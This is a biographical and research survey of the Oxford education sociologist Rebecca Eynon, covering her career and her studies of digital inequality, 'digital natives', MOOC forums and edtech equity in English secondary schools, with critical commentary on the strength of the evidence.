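# Rebecca Eynon: career and research on education, the internet and AI

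## Who is Rebecca Eynon, and how did the joint Oxford post come about?

Rebecca Eynon, Professor of Education, the Internet and Society at the University of Oxford, studies who gains and who loses when people use digital technology to learn, at school and later in life. Two departments share the post. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) studies the internet and its place in society, mostly with social science methods, and the Department of Education trains teachers and researches teaching and learning. According to its *Annual Review 2021-22* (2022), the Department of Education had 780 students on postgraduate courses; it had 133 doctoral students and 190 trainee teachers.

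Eynon is a sociologist of education. Sociologists of education study how schools and universities fit into the society around them, such as why children from richer families tend to get better results or who decides what a school teaches. Eynon asks similar questions about educational technology, or edtech, which here means any digital hardware or software used in schools, including general tools such as email and search. Much of the work also concerns digital inequality, the differences between social groups in access to digital technology, skill with it and benefit from it. Benefit matters as well as access because two people with the same laptop and connection may still get very different things out of them.

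Research on education and the internet needs two departments. A pupil might share one phone with two siblings and have homework to do online. People who study the internet can investigate how many households are in that position and why, while education researchers can study what the school does about it. Either answer is of limited use without the other. It is less clear how the joint post first came about. Probably the best explanation available is that Eynon had already worked in departments of communications, education and sociology before arriving in Oxford.

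### Training and early posts

According to the usual account, Eynon earned a degree in psychology with statistics from the University of London in 1995 and a master's in mass communications from the University of Leicester in 1997. That account cites no university record for either degree, so both are somewhat uncertain. Eynon's early jobs are better documented. Eynon was a researcher and part-time lecturer at Leicester's Centre for Mass Communication Research from 1997 to 1999, then a research fellow in the Department of Education at the University of Birmingham from 1999 to 2000. These dates come from *Dr. Rebecca Eynon*, an undated profile from the Universität der Bundeswehr München.

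Eynon then took a doctorate in the Department of Sociology at City University in London. Some accounts date it to 2003, but the thesis's title page is dated February 2004. Her supervisor was Frank Webster, a sociologist known for sceptical writing about the "information society", the idea that computing and communications have created a new kind of society. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the main public funder of social science in Britain, paid for the research.

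### The thesis on the web in university teaching

Eynon wrote the thesis in response to the optimism about technology then common in British government policy. Universities had to teach more students with less money for each of them, and policy documents presented new technology as a solution. Eynon objected to the underlying assumption that a technology has effects of its own, more or less regardless of who uses it and where. Sociologists call this technological determinism. Eynon thought pessimistic predictions that the web would degrade or even finish off the campus university rested on the same mistake. Both sides lacked detailed evidence of what lecturers and students were actually doing.

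In the thesis *The use of the World Wide Web in teaching and learning*, Eynon (2004) followed six modules for one semester each. Three were at a traditional "red brick" university, which Eynon calls Old U, and three were at a nearby former polytechnic, which Eynon calls New U. The Old U modules were in law, dentistry and English, and the New U modules were in midwifery, German and cultural studies. Eynon organised the work around a simple model from communications research with four parts: the social context, the production of a message, its content and its audience. The lecturers were the producers, the module websites were the content and the students were the audience.

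Students filled in questionnaires at the start and end of each module and took a test of learning styles in between. Some also joined focus groups or gave interviews. Eynon interviewed the lecturers and other university staff, read national and institutional policy documents, and analysed the websites and some of the students' posts on online discussion boards.

The six lecturers had wanted different things from the web. The law lecturer hoped that a wide range of easily available material would make students more interested in the subject. Students liked the convenience, but Eynon found in interviews and focus groups that they used the site mainly because it helped with assessment or because they had to. The dentistry lecturer wanted only a "filing cabinet" of reliable information for students who encountered clinical procedures at different times and under different teachers. These students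 used the site much as the lecturer had planned.

These cases gave little support to the hope that websites would save money by letting universities teach more students with fewer staff. In the German module, the most relevant case, contact hours had fallen and the lecturer used a discussion board to make up for the loss. Students got their practice in written German, but the lecturer spent the missing hours online, so there was no real saving in staff time. The English lecturer did save time, mainly on handing out paper copies and answering routine queries. Cultural studies was the only case in which the web replaced any face-to-face teaching, and it replaced only part of it, in the second half of the semester.

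Eynon also asked about internet access. Almost 70% of cultural studies students at New U had the internet at their term-time address, compared with just over half of those in law and English and under half of those in dentistry at the older university, where students might have been expected to be better connected. Eynon suggested that this was because more New U students were living at home. The midwifery students, who were more mixed in age and educational background, went online least, and a quarter did so once a month or less. Some of these comparisons are shaky, because the German figures rest on three students who lived together and shared a computer, and the English students answered by email, which may have left out those who seldom used it.

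Eynon concluded that the web was adding to what staff and students at the two universities already did, for better and worse, rather than radically changing teaching. How much it added depended on the subject, the department and what each person wanted from it. She also concluded that neither university regarded the web as a solution to its problems. The students were not asking for more of it, particularly if it meant less time with their lecturers.

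Six modules are enough to show that the sweeping claims did not hold everywhere, since a few well-described cases can do that. They cannot show what was typical of British universities, as Eynon accepted. The study also did not measure whether students learned more, or at what cost. Eynon argued that this question has no straightforward answer because so much depends on the setting, though the thesis concedes that lecturers and universities need some information on which to base decisions. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves open the question that would matter most to a head of department with a budget.

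A more serious gap, in Eynon's view, was that the study had looked too narrowly at the websites and too little at the rest of student life. The interviews and focus groups had also missed students who did not use the sites, although everyone had been invited. Eynon recommended observation and student diaries for future work, and thought more attention to commercial organisations would also have helped. Later research addressed many of these points. For example, researchers spend long periods observing in the ESRC-funded project in English secondary schools that Eynon now leads.

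### From research fellow to professor

After the doctorate, Eynon spent another year at City, from 2004 to 2005, as an ESRC postdoctoral fellow, and then moved to Oxford. It is uncertain whether two departments shared the Oxford post from the start. An author note on The Portobello Bookshop's *Rebecca Eynon* page lists Eynon as both a research fellow at the OII and a lecturer in the Department of Education. The note dates from 2011 or later, because it mentions a journal editorship that began that year. The profile from the Universität der Bundeswehr München gives a higher rank, associate professor and senior research fellow, so the promotion came between 2011 and 2020. Eynon also held a British Academy fellowship in 2013 and 2014 for work on internet use and social mobility, and published *Teenagers and Technology* (2013) with the Oxford education researcher Chris Davies.

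In November 2020, the University of Oxford's official notices, *Council, Committees & Congregation*, listed Eynon among the successful candidates in that year's Recognition of Distinction exercise, which gives the title of full professor to people who already work at the university. An established chair, by contrast, is a separate post that someone has to vacate or endow. St Cross College's *Four St Cross Fellows Awarded Professorships*, about other academics successful in the same round, lists the criteria: an internationally recognised research record with significant influence on the field, outstanding teaching, and real involvement in the life of the university or a college. Eynon's title therefore recognised work she had already done in the joint post.

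The Academy of Social Sciences elected Eynon a fellow on 9 March 2026. It has around 1,700 fellows, chosen by independent peer review. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Rebecca Eynon elected to prestigious Academy of Social Sciences Fellowship* (2026) presents Eynon's research as a response to "the uncritical hype that surrounds digital technologies and AI". That description is accurate but incomplete, and an employer's announcement is bound to be flattering. It would also have fitted the 2004 thesis almost as well with "the web" in place of "AI".

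### Editing, teaching and advice

From 2011 to 2021, Eynon co-edited *Learning, Media and Technology*, an academic journal on digital media and education. Eynon remains on its editorial board and also serves on the boards of the *British Journal of Sociology of Education* and *Information and Learning Sciences*. Editors help decide which research is published, so the co-editor role gave Eynon some influence over the direction of the field.

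At the Department of Education, Eynon convenes the Critical Digital Education Research Group, which encourages sociological work on technology in learning. "Critical" here means that members ask whose interests a technology serves and do not assume that it is beneficial. The seminars she has helped to organise, listed on Oxford's events site OxTalks, include one in November 2023 on edtech start-ups, with Mathias Decuypere of KU Leuven in Belgium, and one in January 2024 on the challenges of communicative AI in education, with Andreas Breiter.

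Eynon teaches on the education department's MSc in Education (Digital and Social Change) and the Oxford Internet Institute (OII)'s MSc in Social Science of the Internet. An earlier biography on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists Eynon as co-convenor of a previous education course called Learning and Technology. The newer title matches Eynon's interests fairly closely, though that doesn't show that Eynon was behind the change. Eynon also supervises students in both departments for the DPhil, Oxford's name for the PhD. The doctoral students listed on Eynon's OII profile study subjects including creativity among video game players and the choice to disconnect from digital life.

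Outside Oxford, Eynon is an international investigator at the Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child, which the Australian Research Council funds to study children's experiences of digital technology. *Rebecca Eynon*, a short University of Edinburgh profile, describes the role as work on education and "datafication", which means turning what people do, in this case children at school, into data that others can store and analyse. Eynon is also on the steering board of the Swiss National Science Foundation's programme on digital transformation and on an advisory committee of the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland.

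In Britain, Eynon has given evidence to the Education Select Committee, the MPs who scrutinise education policy, and contributed expertise to research by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Eynon has also given unpaid advice to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, the RSA and the Digital Access for All Taskforce. The Oxford Internet Institute adds that UNESCO, the OECD and the World Bank are among the organisations that have cited Eynon's work. This is good evidence that policy bodies read the research, but weaker evidence that they acted on it.

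### Funders and paid work

On her undated Oxford Internet Institute profile, Eynon discloses paid advisory work for the Good Things Foundation, a British charity that helps people get online, and the Robertson Foundation. She also lists her research funders from the previous five years. Most are public or charitable: UK taxpayers, the ESRC, the European Commission, the Australian Research Council, Oxford's John Fell Fund, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. Two are companies, Google and the confectionery maker Ferrero. Earlier funders included BECTA, a government agency that promoted technology in British schools until it closed in 2011.

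Google is the funder that matters most here because it supplies schools with email, search and classroom software, and so belongs to the industry whose products Eynon studies. Taking its money doesn't prove bias, and many internet researchers have done the same. The disclosure helps readers judge for themselves, but Eynon doesn't state how much each funder gave or which project it paid for, so they can't tell from the list whether any of Google's money went into research on schools.

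## What did Eynon's studies find about who benefits from the internet?

For the thesis, Eynon followed students on six university modules. In much of the later work, usually with co-authors, Eynon used large surveys to study who in Britain benefits from the internet. Broadly, these studies found that education, money, experience and help from other people all matter, and that age matters less than many people had assumed. It is harder to establish how far the internet itself improves anyone's position.

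### The digital native debate

In 2001 the writer Marc Prensky argued that people born after about 1980 were "digital natives", who had grown up with computers, video games and the internet. He thought this had probably changed their brains, since brains do adapt to their surroundings. In his view, digital natives like to get information fast and do several things at once, and they prefer games to "serious" work. Their teachers are "digital immigrants", who can learn the language of technology but never speak it like a native. He concluded that schools should teach faster and less step by step, and make more use of computer games.

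The idea of "digital natives" became popular with journalists and politicians before anyone had tested it properly. *The 'digital natives' debate* (Bennett, Maton and Kervin, 2008) reviewed the main claims and compared the discussion to a moral panic. *Digital natives* (Helsper and Eynon, 2009) counted 48 British newspaper articles that had used the term in the previous year. Only two articles in one large database of academic research had ever mentioned it, and twelve in another.

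Eynon and Ellen Helsper, a media researcher at the London School of Economics, used the 2007 Oxford Internet Survey, a face-to-face survey of 2,350 people aged 14 and over with a response rate of 77%. Most of their analysis covers the 1,578 who used the internet. Writers on digital natives seldom defined the term exactly, so Helsper and Eynon listed the characteristics they would expect: having a range of devices at home, multitasking, feeling confident online, turning to the internet first for information and using it for learning. They then compared three possible explanations for this behaviour, which were age, years of experience online, and how many of twelve kinds of activity, such as shopping, banking or checking facts, people used the internet for.

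Age made a difference. Among internet users, 87% of 14- to 17-year-olds multitasked, compared with 52% of those aged 45 to 54. But there was no sharp break around the birth year of 1980, where Prensky's theory puts it. People aged 25 to 34, most of them born before 1980, multitasked about as much as those aged 18 to 24. Even among 45- to 54-year-olds, 71% turned first to the internet when they needed information for school or work, not far below the 80% of the youngest group. The big drop in that share came after 55, and many teachers are younger than that.

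Helsper and Eynon next used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They also accounted for gender, education and whether the household had children. The figures below are standardised, so a number further from zero means a stronger link, and a minus sign means older people scored lower.

| Sign of being a digital native | Age | Years online | Range of activities |
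|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices at home | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Going to the internet first | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Multitasking | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in own skills | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The range of things people did online was the best predictor every time. It was also a much better predictor than the others for three kinds of learning activity, but those results are harder to interpret because the same three were among the twelve activities used to measure range. More educated people were more confident and more likely to go online for training or to check a fact. Men were more likely than women to turn to the internet first.

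The survey is good evidence against a divide between two generations, but weaker evidence about what makes people skilled. Because it was taken at one moment, it can't show whether doing more online makes people confident or confident people do more online. Respondents also rated their own skills instead of being tested. Helsper and Eynon accepted that the survey provided no evidence about whether young people's brains were different.

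They worried that the label could do harm. Teachers who believe in digital natives may assume that every pupil already knows how to use the technology, and parents may decide that they have nothing to offer. Helsper's later chapter for the OECD supports the main result. It concluded that people's circumstances and experience, rather than age in itself, determine whether they are digitally included, and that young people probably vary as much as older people do. The idea of digital natives has survived, and Eynon, also writing for the OECD, thought it might even be gaining ground in discussions of education and public services. Researchers were still finding gaps in pupils' skills in English classrooms in the 2020s.

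### Teenagers with and without the internet at home

*Teenagers and Technology* (Davies and Eynon, 2013) draws on a project that Chris Davies directed. The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 randomly selected households and, between 2008 and 2011, interviewed more than 200 teenagers and their families.

The researchers estimated that around 10% of teenagers had no internet connection at home, most of them in poorer households. By 2012, official figures suggested that the share had fallen to 5%, or about 300,000 young people by the researchers' estimate, though Eynon said a precise number was difficult to give. Schools were already setting homework that needed online research, and teenagers without a connection felt shut out of both schoolwork and friendships. One 14-year-old boy said that his coursework would decide which groups he joined the following year, and that classmates with the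 internet could get higher marks. Another teenager used to phone his father, who lived elsewhere and had a connection, and wait for the material to arrive by post.

The book was more positive about technology than much of Eynon's other work. According to a press release republished by the Oxford Internet Institute, the benefits far outweighed any perceived risks. Davies and Eynon found no evidence that the technology stopped teenagers from concentrating on serious study, and they thought parents focused too much on the distractions of social networking. Some teenagers, however, complained of arguments on Facebook that grew as other people joined in.

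Journalists mostly covered the findings about homework. PCR, a trade magazine for the computer industry, published *No Wikipedia makes homework really hard* (2013). In India, the Deccan Herald reported that teenagers without the internet and mobile phones were at an educational disadvantage, although the press release had made that claim only about home internet. Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, also covered the findings. All three relied on the same quotations, so their coverage adds no evidence for the findings.

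The interviews show convincingly how exclusion felt. They are less useful for estimating how much exclusion affected marks, because teenagers without an internet connection were also poorer, and poverty affects results in many other ways. BECTA, which had an interest in promoting school technology, paid for part of the research.

Young people with internet access differed in how they used it. Eynon wrote *A typology of young people's Internet use* (2011) with Lars-Erik Malmberg, a specialist in quantitative methods at the Department of Education who became one of her most regular co-authors. The paper used a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 young people in the UK to sort them into four groups by what they did online outside school. According to a blog summary, ShockMD's *4 Types of Internet Use among Children*, the smallest group, the "active participators", made up 14%.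 They went online most often for all five activities in the study and were the most likely to contribute to something like a blog or a wiki. The typology describes habits and doesn't measure whether one group learned more than another.

Eynon then turned to young people who were barely online. In *On the periphery?*, presented at a London conference in 2011, Eynon proposed combining research on digital inclusion with research on new forms of literacy to understand these young people's position. Eynon and Anne Geniets gave the fullest account in *The digital skills paradox* (2016), which describes a vicious circle. Young people with poor access and few people to help them don't get the practice they need to become skilled. Without skills they get little out of the internet, so they see little reason to practise. Eynon and Geniets concluded that someone had to intervene, because these young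 people could not be left to teach themselves, as the digital native idea would suggest.

In *Addressing digital inequalities amongst young people*, Wilkin, Huw Davies and Eynon followed a two-year scheme in England in which a school and a local council gave laptops and internet access to 30 teenagers who lacked them. In *Tackling digital inequality*, an Oxford Internet Institute interview about the research, the three say that the scheme fell short of its ambitions despite good intentions. They blame the incentives facing schools and internet providers. A study of 30 families in one area can't establish whether such schemes work in general, but it does show that providing equipment is not always enough.

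Later research reached a similar conclusion about disadvantage. *Slipping Through the Net* (Helsper, 2016), a report for the youth charity The Prince's Trust, found that young people from poorer backgrounds were at the greatest risk of missing out on the benefits of being online, especially in education and work. *Problematising engagement with technologies in transitions of young people* (Szpakowicz, 2022) cites that finding but argues that research on young people's digital divides has significant shortcomings.

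### Internet use and social class

British governments had promoted the internet as a way for people to get on in life. Eynon's British Academy project studied adults from less well-off backgrounds who appeared to be using the internet successfully to improve their circumstances. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social inequalities in the network era* calls them the "unexpectedly digitally included".

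A few years later, in *Moving on up in the Information Society?* (2018), Eynon, Deetjen and Malmberg tested the link between internet use and social mobility on a much larger group. They followed 2,155 people through two long-running British household surveys, using answers from 1997/98, 2002/03, 2007/08 and 2012/13, and left out full-time students and retired people. They grouped people into four social classes by occupation: managers and professionals, intermediate occupations, routine and manual work, and people who had never worked or had been unemployed for a long time.

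The simple comparison is striking. Among people who were in routine and manual jobs in 1997/98, 60% of those already online had moved up by 2012/13, compared with 17% of those who never went online. But early users were probably different to begin with, for example better educated. To deal with this, Eynon and colleagues estimated two equations together:

- class now = *a* × class five years ago + *b* × internet use five years ago + other factors
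- internet use now = *c* × internet use five years ago + *d* × class five years ago + other factors

The other factors were age, gender, education and health. If *b*, the most important number, is above zero, internet users tended to end up in a higher class than non-users who had started in the same class and were similar in those four respects. The second equation allows for class to affect internet use, since people in better jobs may be more likely to go online.

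Between 1997/98 and 2002/03 the researchers found no link in either direction, perhaps because few people were online and the internet was not yet part of everyday life. After that, internet use modestly predicted a higher class later on, with *b* at 0.13 for the next five years and 0.10 for the five after that. The effect of class on later internet use, *d*, was 0.13 and then 0.21. Previous class was by far the best predictor of current class, at 0.61 to 0.80.

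Going online may have helped people move up, since they went online first and could find jobs and learn skills there, but something else may have caused both. For example, people who like trying new things might have gone online early and also been quicker to apply for better jobs. Controlling for their class in 2002 wouldn't remove this problem, because they had not yet been promoted. Eynon and colleagues raise the possibility of a common cause and accept that their results do not prove causation, but they also write that internet use "has a positive effect" on mobility, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows.

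Until the last wave, the surveys also recorded only whether people used the internet, so the researchers couldn't compare uses such as job hunting and watching videos. The number of professional jobs was growing too, so people could move up without gaining on anyone else, and the study did not measure these relative changes. The best reading is probably the researchers' most cautious one, that going online may not have given people much of an advantage, but staying offline may have left them behind.

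### Digital skills for adults

Eynon's *Becoming digitally literate* (2021) reports telephone interviews with 30 adults from the group she had called "unexpectedly included", who were well placed to explain how they had learned to use the internet. They were confident online but lived in the most deprived fifth of areas in England and had household incomes below £20,000, when the median was £26,500. Eynon found some of them through the Oxford Internet Survey and others through a recruitment agency.

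Most had started because they had an opportunity, something they wanted to do and someone who encouraged them. One woman got a computer to help with her daughter's schooling and ended up reading the local newspaper on it. They went on learning by trial and error, from YouTube videos and, when they got stuck, from a friend or relative who was good with technology. Few had taken a course.

This worked fairly well, but people could only learn about things they or someone they knew had come across. Some also disliked the internet's effects on people around them. They mentioned payday loans that were too easy to get, job losses from automation and the government's monitoring of benefit claimants' job searches.

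Eynon compared these accounts with English policy. She thought the national standards for essential digital skills, which came into use in August 2020, were too narrow. In them, "creating content" mostly meant formatting documents and entering data, and being responsible online meant things like knowing how to report a concern. Eynon argued that such standards teach people to be obedient users of commercial products, when they need digital literacy, which includes being able to question technology and help change it. She thought the standards took this approach partly because companies were involved. The government's Digital Skills Partnership included Google, one of Eynon's funders, as well as BT, IBM and Lloyds Banking Group.

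The criticism of the standards is persuasive, but the interviews support only part of the alternative. Eynon chose people who had already succeeded, so their experience may not show what someone struggling to get online needs. A person who has to fill in a benefits form by Friday needs the operational skills that Eynon finds too narrow, though probably others too. Eynon also did not test whether a broader course would attract more people or teach them better. In a related paper, *Lifelong learning and the Internet*, Eynon and Malmberg (2020) argue that attempts to widen adult learning through the internet have failed before and will keep failing unless policymakers take social structures into account.

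### Learning in a crowd

One of the 30 interviewees, a man caring for his housebound wife, had been looking for free courses online but had never heard of massive open online courses (MOOCs), which universities had been offering for several years to anyone with an internet connection. Supporters of MOOCs hoped that thousands of people around the world would learn from each other as well as from the lecturer.

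Eynon had already studied whether this happened, with Nabeel Gillani, then in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, and Taha Yasseri and Isis Hjorth of the Oxford Internet Institute. Their 2014 paper, *Structural limitations of learning in a crowd*, analysed the discussion forums of a six-week business strategy course that ran twice in 2013. Only roughly one in twenty of the people who registered ever posted, about 4,500 of nearly 90,000 in the first run and about 3,300 of over 77,000 in the second.

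The researchers mapped the forums as networks, with a point for each person who posted and a line between any two people who had posted in the same thread. Many lines meant little, since two people might each have said hello in a thread with hundreds of posts. To find the meaningful ones, the team simulated many alternative forums in which each person posted just as much but in different threads. They kept a line only if the two people had appeared together far more often than in the simulations.

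In the section where students discussed weekly business cases, this removed 44% of the lines in the first course and 39% in the second. In the study groups section, it removed more than 70% in both courses. Many people went there only to introduce themselves, and some then moved to other sites such as Facebook.

To see how much each discussion depended on a few people, the team removed participants from the network one at a time, starting with whoever most often provided the shortest link between others. The study groups broke up quickly. The discussions of business cases and the final project held together longer, and longer still in the second course. The researchers suggest this may have been because 8% of each student's marks in the second course depended on other students' votes for their posts.

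They also simulated how a piece of information might spread. It started with one random person and had a 1% chance of passing along each connection at every step. The researchers measured how long it took to reach half the network, then compared this with a shuffled version in which everyone had the same number of connections but to different people. In every section of the forum, information spread more slowly in the real network. It tended to get stuck in small clusters of people who mostly talked to each other. Gillani and colleagues concluded that people mostly exchanged knowledge in small, short-lived groups, and that there was no truly global discussion.

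This is a clever way to study a conversation too big for anyone to read, but it has several limits. The networks left out people who read without posting, and there were more than three times as many readers as posters. Two people in the same thread may never have replied to each other, and the spread of information was simulated. The results also come from a single course. Small groups are not necessarily bad for learning.

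In *Communication Communities in MOOCs* (Gillani, Osborne and colleagues, 2014), the team also grouped learners by the content of their posts and found that the groups differed in background and in how well they did on the course. Other researchers had already found that most people taking MOOCs had degrees, so these free courses were attracting many people who had already benefited from education, and even they did not all take part in the same way.

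In a later chapter on methods, *Understanding Communication Patterns in MOOCs* (2016), Eynon, Hjorth and colleagues argue that researchers need to combine this kind of data with interviews and observation. Their own interviews were limited because mainly the most committed learners agreed to talk. They also describe an experiment in which they sent nearly 200,000 emails inviting students on a business course to join forum discussions. Emails that named other participants got fewer clicks than emails that didn't, and on average fewer than 5% of recipients clicked. The team could not tell how much the emails had increased discussion because there was no consistent group of students who received none.

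## What did the study of technology in English secondary schools find?

Eynon's project in English secondary schools, "Towards equity focused approaches to EdTech", relied mainly on the kind of observation that the MOOC researchers had called for. It ran from December 2022 to October 2026 and was one of nine projects in the ESRC's Education Research Programme. Eynon led it and worked with Laura Hakimi of the OII and Louise Couceiro, now at the University of Melbourne.

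The team wanted to know whether technology makes schools fairer. They chose ethnography because few people had looked closely at what happens when a class uses technology. In *Oxford academics launch project to research the impact of technology*, Eynon and Hakimi (2022) announced ethnographies in seven schools, and the Oxford Department of Education's *Towards equity focused approaches to EdTech* still gives that number. The team seems to have completed six. *Ten design proposals for EdTech*, a working paper from the project, draws on six schools, and a 2026 journal article also gives the total as six, though its case study uses only three of them. It is unclear why the number fell.

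A researcher spent a term in each school. According to the EdTech Equity Project's *Research foundations*, the team chose schools that differed in location, local wealth, and their pupils' ethnicity, first language and special educational needs. They also considered exam results and how much technology each school had. A sample like this can help show how much schools vary, but not how common anything is across England.

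### Three kinds of fairness

The team took its idea of fairness from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that injustice has three dimensions. People may have too few resources, lack recognition for who they are and what they need, or lack representation, meaning a say in decisions that affect them. Edtech policy mostly deals with resources.

*Disparities in digital infrastructure* (2026), one of several sets of quotations that the EdTech Equity Project printed for workshops, includes an example of a resource problem. A pupil with a drama essay due in a few days was trying to write it on a phone because a brother usually needed the computer for work. The project's *Targeted tech?* (2026) illustrates a problem of recognition. It quotes a teacher who had noticed that White British pupils could see themselves in many of the topics on learning platforms, and who wondered what that was like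 for pupils from ethnic minorities. Representation was a problem at a school the team calls Draymoor Academy. The trust that ran the school made most decisions about technology, and teachers and pupils had little freedom in how they used it.

A laptop would help the first pupil a great deal but do nothing about the other two problems, so the team thinks a policy of handing out equipment is too narrow.

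### Auditing a maths platform

In *Uncovering Edtech's Embedded Values*, Couceiro, Eynon and Hakimi (2026) describe a socio-technical audit, a method that combines watching lessons with studying the software itself. A researcher who only watches lessons can see a pupil give up on a piece of software without knowing what in it was the cause, while one who only studies the software has to guess how pupils will react. They apply the method to Strobe Maths, a pseudonym for a homework platform that many English schools use.

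In each school, the researcher first picked the edtech that people used most. She then worked through Strobe Maths in the roles of school manager, teacher and pupil, following three common tasks in each. She used a list of questions, such as where the opening page directs users and which values the design promotes. She couldn't take the role of a parent because the team had not asked for consent to that kind of access.

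Next, she watched pupils use the platform in lessons, support sessions and homework clubs. She also ran workshops and interviewed teachers, pupils and parents, some of whom showed her how they used it. She then analysed all the material together for common themes. The material from the three schools includes 173 classroom observations, 42 interviews with teachers, 67 with pupils and 18 with parents or carers.

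Strobe Maths uses a pupil's first 100 questions to build a profile of pace and performance, and then sets "personalised" homework. The most prominent thing on the teacher's opening page is a table showing who has handed in their work. One click brings up each pupil's percentage of correct answers, working time and completion date, with those who have done least at the top. Teachers can also see answers to individual questions, but those in all three schools said they didn't have time to look. Pupils see each week's homework in red, orange or green. It turns green only when they have got every question right, however many attempts that takes. The researchers concluded that the design emphasises completion, time spent and punctuality.

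All three schools adopted these values, but in different ways. At Draymoor, teachers put the table on the whiteboard and read out the names of pupils who would get a detention. A 12-year-old there complained that someone could spend 40 minutes, score 20% and avoid detention, while someone who scored 90% in 12 minutes would get one. Milborough High turned completion into a competition between classes. Hawthorne Park, the best-resourced of the three, had a lunchtime "homework club" where pupils could eat and chat while they caught up.

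Many pupils found ways to avoid the work. They guessed until they were right, paid classmates between £1 and £5 to do it, or photographed the questions with an AI app. One 13-year-old said that homework took half an hour with the app and an hour and a half, in tears, without it. The platform can't detect how a pupil got a correct answer and, as some pupils realised, may then set harder questions. Pupils who cheat because they are struggling can therefore end up with work even further beyond their ability.

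The same software also worked differently depending on who was there to help. Draymoor sent about 70 pupils a day who had broken its behaviour policy to a room with space for 27. The school had recently put in devices so that these pupils could keep up with their work. The staff member in charge said behaviour had improved, but at any given time fewer than one in five pupils were using the learning platforms, and there weren't enough adults to help them. In a support room at Milborough, a boy who sometimes googled the answers talked the questions through when a teaching assistant sat with him.

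The audit is convincing about how a screen can direct a busy teacher's attention, but it is less clear how much the software is to blame. Schools decided on the detentions, and Hawthorne Park used the same table more gently. Teachers also cared about finished homework long before they had dashboards. The article argues that disadvantaged pupils fared worst, but its evidence comes from observations and interviews, without a count of which pupils were punished.

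The audit also doesn't establish whether Strobe Maths helps pupils learn maths. A teacher at Hawthorne Park had made a graph showing that pupils who completed more assignments got better mock exam results. But hard-working pupils would probably do well at both, so the graph is weak evidence that the software helped. The researchers doubted that every pupil benefited, but they had no test of their own.

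### When weak readers use reading software

In *Turning back the page on digital literacy* (2026), the same three researchers examine an adaptive platform for improving literacy. They describe three classroom scenes from two schools, in which pupils' reading and writing affected how they used the software. Couceiro (2025), in *(Digital) literacy and EdTech*, explains that adaptive edtech keeps assessing pupils and uses fixed rules to choose what each of them does next. A teacher in the project described an English product of this kind, in which pupils had to get to 100. They moved up quickly if they made no mistakes, but one mistake brought more practice. The teacher thought the theory was good but said pupils found it negative and frustrating.

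The researchers analyse the scenes using a theory from Louise Rosenblatt, who studied how people read literature. Rosenblatt argued that meaning comes from a "transaction" between the reader and the text. The researchers treat the technology as the text and the pupil as its reader. They identify a series of breakdowns, when a pupil can't get anything meaningful from the software because its design takes too little account of how reading and digital skills depend on each other.

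Another of the project's classroom observations shows how this can happen. A pupil struggled to read many of the questions and multiple-choice answers. The software did not always offer to read them aloud, and he became visibly disheartened. If a program treats a misread question as a wrong answer, it will set more practice that the pupil will also struggle to read. Schools may therefore be giving this software to the pupils least able to use it alone.

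Three scenes are too few to show how often pupils get stuck. Better design would remove some of the obstacles. Teachers at the project's workshops praised translation software, screen readers and speech-to-text for letting some pupils take part more independently (Couceiro, 2026, *Designing EdTech for equity workshops*).

### Skills, equipment and teachers' time

Some pupils lacked basic computer skills. In one music lesson, three pupils asked what the "@" sign meant while copying their login details from the whiteboard. Their teacher also had to show pupils how to drag and drop files, which left less time for music. In the EdTech Equity Project's *Digital skills and literacies* (2026), another teacher asks why pupils are learning to code if they can't save a Word document. The team blames the gaps on a lack of technology at home, uneven teaching in primary schools and too little time in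 the secondary curriculum. These gaps are further evidence against the idea of the digital native.

Access to equipment was unequal at home and at school. One teacher pointed out that a pupil with an iPhone might have no data that month, or might share the phone with three other people at home, and would not want to say so. Another competed with colleagues for old laptops that often didn't work. A third had worked in a school where teachers used whatever they found in a cupboard, before moving to one with enough money to try new things.

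Companies often promise that technology will save teachers time. The team found that it made some tasks quicker, such as preparing resources, but created others, such as managing devices and having a backup plan for when they failed. In the EdTech Equity Project's *Reconfiguring teachers' time* (2026), a maths teacher explains that AI can produce ten algebra questions, but a teacher still has to work out which three the class can do. Another teacher wondered whether giving instructions to both the pupil and the computer was an unnecessary step. Another disagreed, saying that technology lightened the load and that colleagues would see this with better training.

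The team concluded that technology rearranges teachers' work more than it reduces it. The Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, also describes the effect on workload as relatively small and unequal. It cites a government survey in which teachers with edtech training were more likely to say technology supported their classroom activities effectively.

The team chose these quotations to start discussions, so they can't show how many teachers or pupils had the same experience. The journal article places two of the quoted pupils at Draymoor, but the workshop materials place them in two different schools.

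### What companies and teachers said

With separate funding, Isabel Goddard and Liam Bekirsky interviewed people at 33 edtech companies, mostly founders and senior developers. *Designing EdTech* (Goddard and Bekirsky, 2025) reports that many products began with a gap someone had noticed in schools. One founder, for example, recorded maths tutorials for classes that were short of a teacher. Academic research seldom shaped the original idea. Companies valued it more when it supported a teaching technique they already used or helped them sell the product. Most asked schools for feedback, but some saw little reason to make big changes because they thought pupils' needs were much the same everywhere. The ethnographies suggest that pupils' needs vary more than these companies thought.

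Goddard and Bekirsky (2025), in *Equity in EdTech*, found that the companies also used "equity" with four main meanings: access to the product, attention to individual needs, better results, and fairness in the use of data. Most companies didn't have detailed enough information about pupils to check whether their product put any group at a disadvantage. They also said that schools wanted better results and value for money, and were not asking for equity. Every company expressed an interest in equity, but they had all volunteered for the interviews, so the industry as a whole is probably less interested.

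The main workshops, in Bristol, Manchester and Edinburgh, brought together 62 people from 36 schools, 11 companies, six universities and three government organisations. One teacher said that AI saved "mental energy" on repetitive tasks, even if it didn't save time. Others worried that new teachers who relied on it to plan lessons would not learn to plan them themselves. Participants also designed their own products, including one to help pupils with low attendance catch up.

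The team also interviewed ten teachers in Wales and held a final workshop for English and maths teachers. The EdTech Equity Project's *Designing EdTech for equity* (2026) reports that maths teachers liked the instant feedback and extra practice. But they doubted that making questions easier or harder counted as personalisation, because the software mostly responds to whether an answer is right, not to how a pupil reached it.

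### Proposals for design and evidence

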